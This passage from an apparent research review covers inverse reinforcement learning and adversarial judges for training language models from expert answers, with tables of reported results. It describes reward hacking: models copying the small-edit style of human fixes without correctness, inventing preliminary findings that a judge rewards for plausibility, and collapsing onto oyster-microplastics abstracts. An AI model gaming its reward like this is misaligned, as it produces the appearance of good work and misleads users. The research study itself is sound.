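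The usual way to train on expert answers is fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce them word by word, much like behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward instead, and usually gets it from people's preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, infer it from the expert answers. They start from a model π₀ and a reward r(a,q) for answer a to question q. If training maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from π₀, the best policy is

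π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) exp( r(a,q)/β ) / Z(q)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Choosing r to make the expert's answers as likely as possible then gives the same kind of update as maximum-entropy IRL, with answers in place of trajectories.

Taking logarithms of the formula shows that even knowing the exact probabilities of the expert's answers would leave an unknown constant in the reward for each question. This resembles the one unknown number per state in the earlier proofs, but here it does no harm because it is the same for every answer to a given question. The difficulty is that there is often only one expert answer per question, so the learner must work out from other questions what makes an answer good.

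The training works like adversarial IRL, with a second language model, or the same one in a second role, as the discriminator, or judge. Cai and colleagues show the judge an expert answer and a model answer side by side and let it declare a tie, since otherwise it could only guess once the two were equally good. They also keep old answers in the judge's training data, as Sapora and colleagues kept old trajectories. Without the old answers, the model cycled through tricks that the judge no longer recognised.

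*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the model it trains. The judge evaluates one answer at a time, and the reward is its estimated probability that the answer is a reference answer. The table compares both methods with fine-tuning and with training on an answer checker.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer checker |
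|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Varied mathematics problems (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiply four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Reach a target number, in code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Find a molecule's formula (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

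The learned rewards are good enough to train on, and in four of the five tasks they were much better than copying. Bou and colleagues trained longer with the learned reward than with the checker, so their last three rows don't show that a learned reward is better than a checker. Every test in the table used new questions of the same kind as in training. The learned reward and the model were also trained together, so the results give little evidence about whether the finished reward could be used to train another model.

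### Style is easier to learn than correctness

A judge can often recognise an expert's work by something other than its quality. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,000 human fixes to faulty Python programs. With the judge's reward alone, the model learned to make small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. When the researchers multiplied this reward by the result of the program's tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The human fixes were both small and correct, but the learned reward captured only their size, the more visible property.

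Bou and colleagues argue that a capable judge stops relying on such cues, because a cue is no longer useful once the model has learned to imitate it. Their results partly support this. Accuracy on the coding task rose from 71.8% to 87.8% when they replaced a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one. But answers to these tasks leave little room for style, so the judge has few cues besides correctness. A bug fix leaves much more room for style, and Damani and colleagues' judge started as a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model it was training. Nobody seems to have tested whether a much larger judge would learn to judge bug fixes by their correctness.

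Even a large judge can fail to detect invented findings in longer texts. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of US medical research proposals from their titles alone, using a judge with 235 billion parameters. When biomedical researchers saw a real abstract beside a generated one, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 37% for abstracts by three leading commercial models. The later abstracts often cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses, which the model must have invented because it had only a title to work from. The judge had no way to check whether findings were real, so it could reward only their plausibility. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

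They also tried a fixed judge, a commercial model told to expect biomedical abstracts. The model being trained earned increasing reward, but 125 of its final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. That judge had not learned from demonstrations, but a learned judge that is frozen and reused might fail in the same way.

### Rewards outside their own subject

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested each reward on subjects other than the one it was learned from. They learned the rewards from worked solutions in school arithmetic, medicine and a broad mix of sciences. To stop the rewards from relying on style, they used the expert's final answer as a simple check and counted a model's own solution as good if its answer matched. For the same reason, they added expert solutions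 with deliberate errors as bad examples.

They then used each reward to pick the best of 16 solutions written by a different model. This was more accurate than picking at random in all 18 combinations of reward and subject. In 12 of them, the reward came from a different subject, and the gain was still as high as 13 percentage points, so the rewards evidently capture something that applies to reasoning in general.

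But picking from a list is an easier test than training, because the candidates come from a competent model that hasn't learned to exploit the reward. Fanconi and colleagues also trained models on the rewards, but only within a single subject at a time. The best of three versions of the reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, though results varied greatly between versions. On arithmetic, one model reached 85.8% with a reward given at the end of the solution and 38.4% with a reward for every piece of text, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

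Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learned a reward from worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, froze it, and used it to train a fresh model on a different collection of mathematics problems without checking any answers. The new model improved about as much as one trained with an answer checker. They also trained on problems that the starting model could not solve. The checker gave almost no useful feedback on these for a long time because nearly every attempt was wrong, while the learned reward led to early progress and higher final accuracy.

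This is the best evidence so far that a reward learned from written solutions can survive retraining and a rise in difficulty. But the reward was not learned from demonstrations alone. While learning it, Wu and colleagues checked the model's answers, treated its correct attempts as further expert examples, and gave correctness ten times the weight of the learned reward. The fresh model also started from the same point as the reward network, and the subject was still mathematics.

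The demonstrators in these studies were often less varied than the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the expert solutions for Wu and colleagues, and GPT-5 wrote those for the number puzzle of Cai and colleagues. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model against a judge that compared its responses with GPT-5-Chat's. A reward learned from one model's solutions may favour that model's habits, and adding more questions would not correct this.

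None of these studies varied the number of subjects while holding the number of solutions fixed. With Fanconi and colleagues' data, a researcher could learn one reward from 6,000 arithmetic solutions and another from 2,000 solutions in each of the three subjects, then use each reward to train new models on a fourth subject, such as law.

### Evidence from comparisons

Most reward models for language models learn from people's choices between two answers, so evidence about them concerns comparisons, not demonstrations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes more than 40,000 such choices by specialists across many tasks and languages, and reward models trained on them led two benchmarks. But specialists may also give better labels, so the result can't be credited to breadth. Label quality does vary. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model often preferred the answer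 that a dataset had marked as worse. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow differing preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, but this doesn't by itself show which training data help. Of these four studies, only *PrefMoE* (2026) makes a controlled comparison, raising the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of choices fixed. A reward model with a single shared encoder got worse, while one that could send different preferences to different parts of its network stayed about the same. This fits the earlier evidence on mixed demonstrators, but the tasks were simulated control problems, not text. None of the four studies isolates whether broader prompts make a reward model more accurate on new kinds of question, and spurious features like those that Tien and colleagues' learned rewards relied on could also persist in a broad set of prompts.
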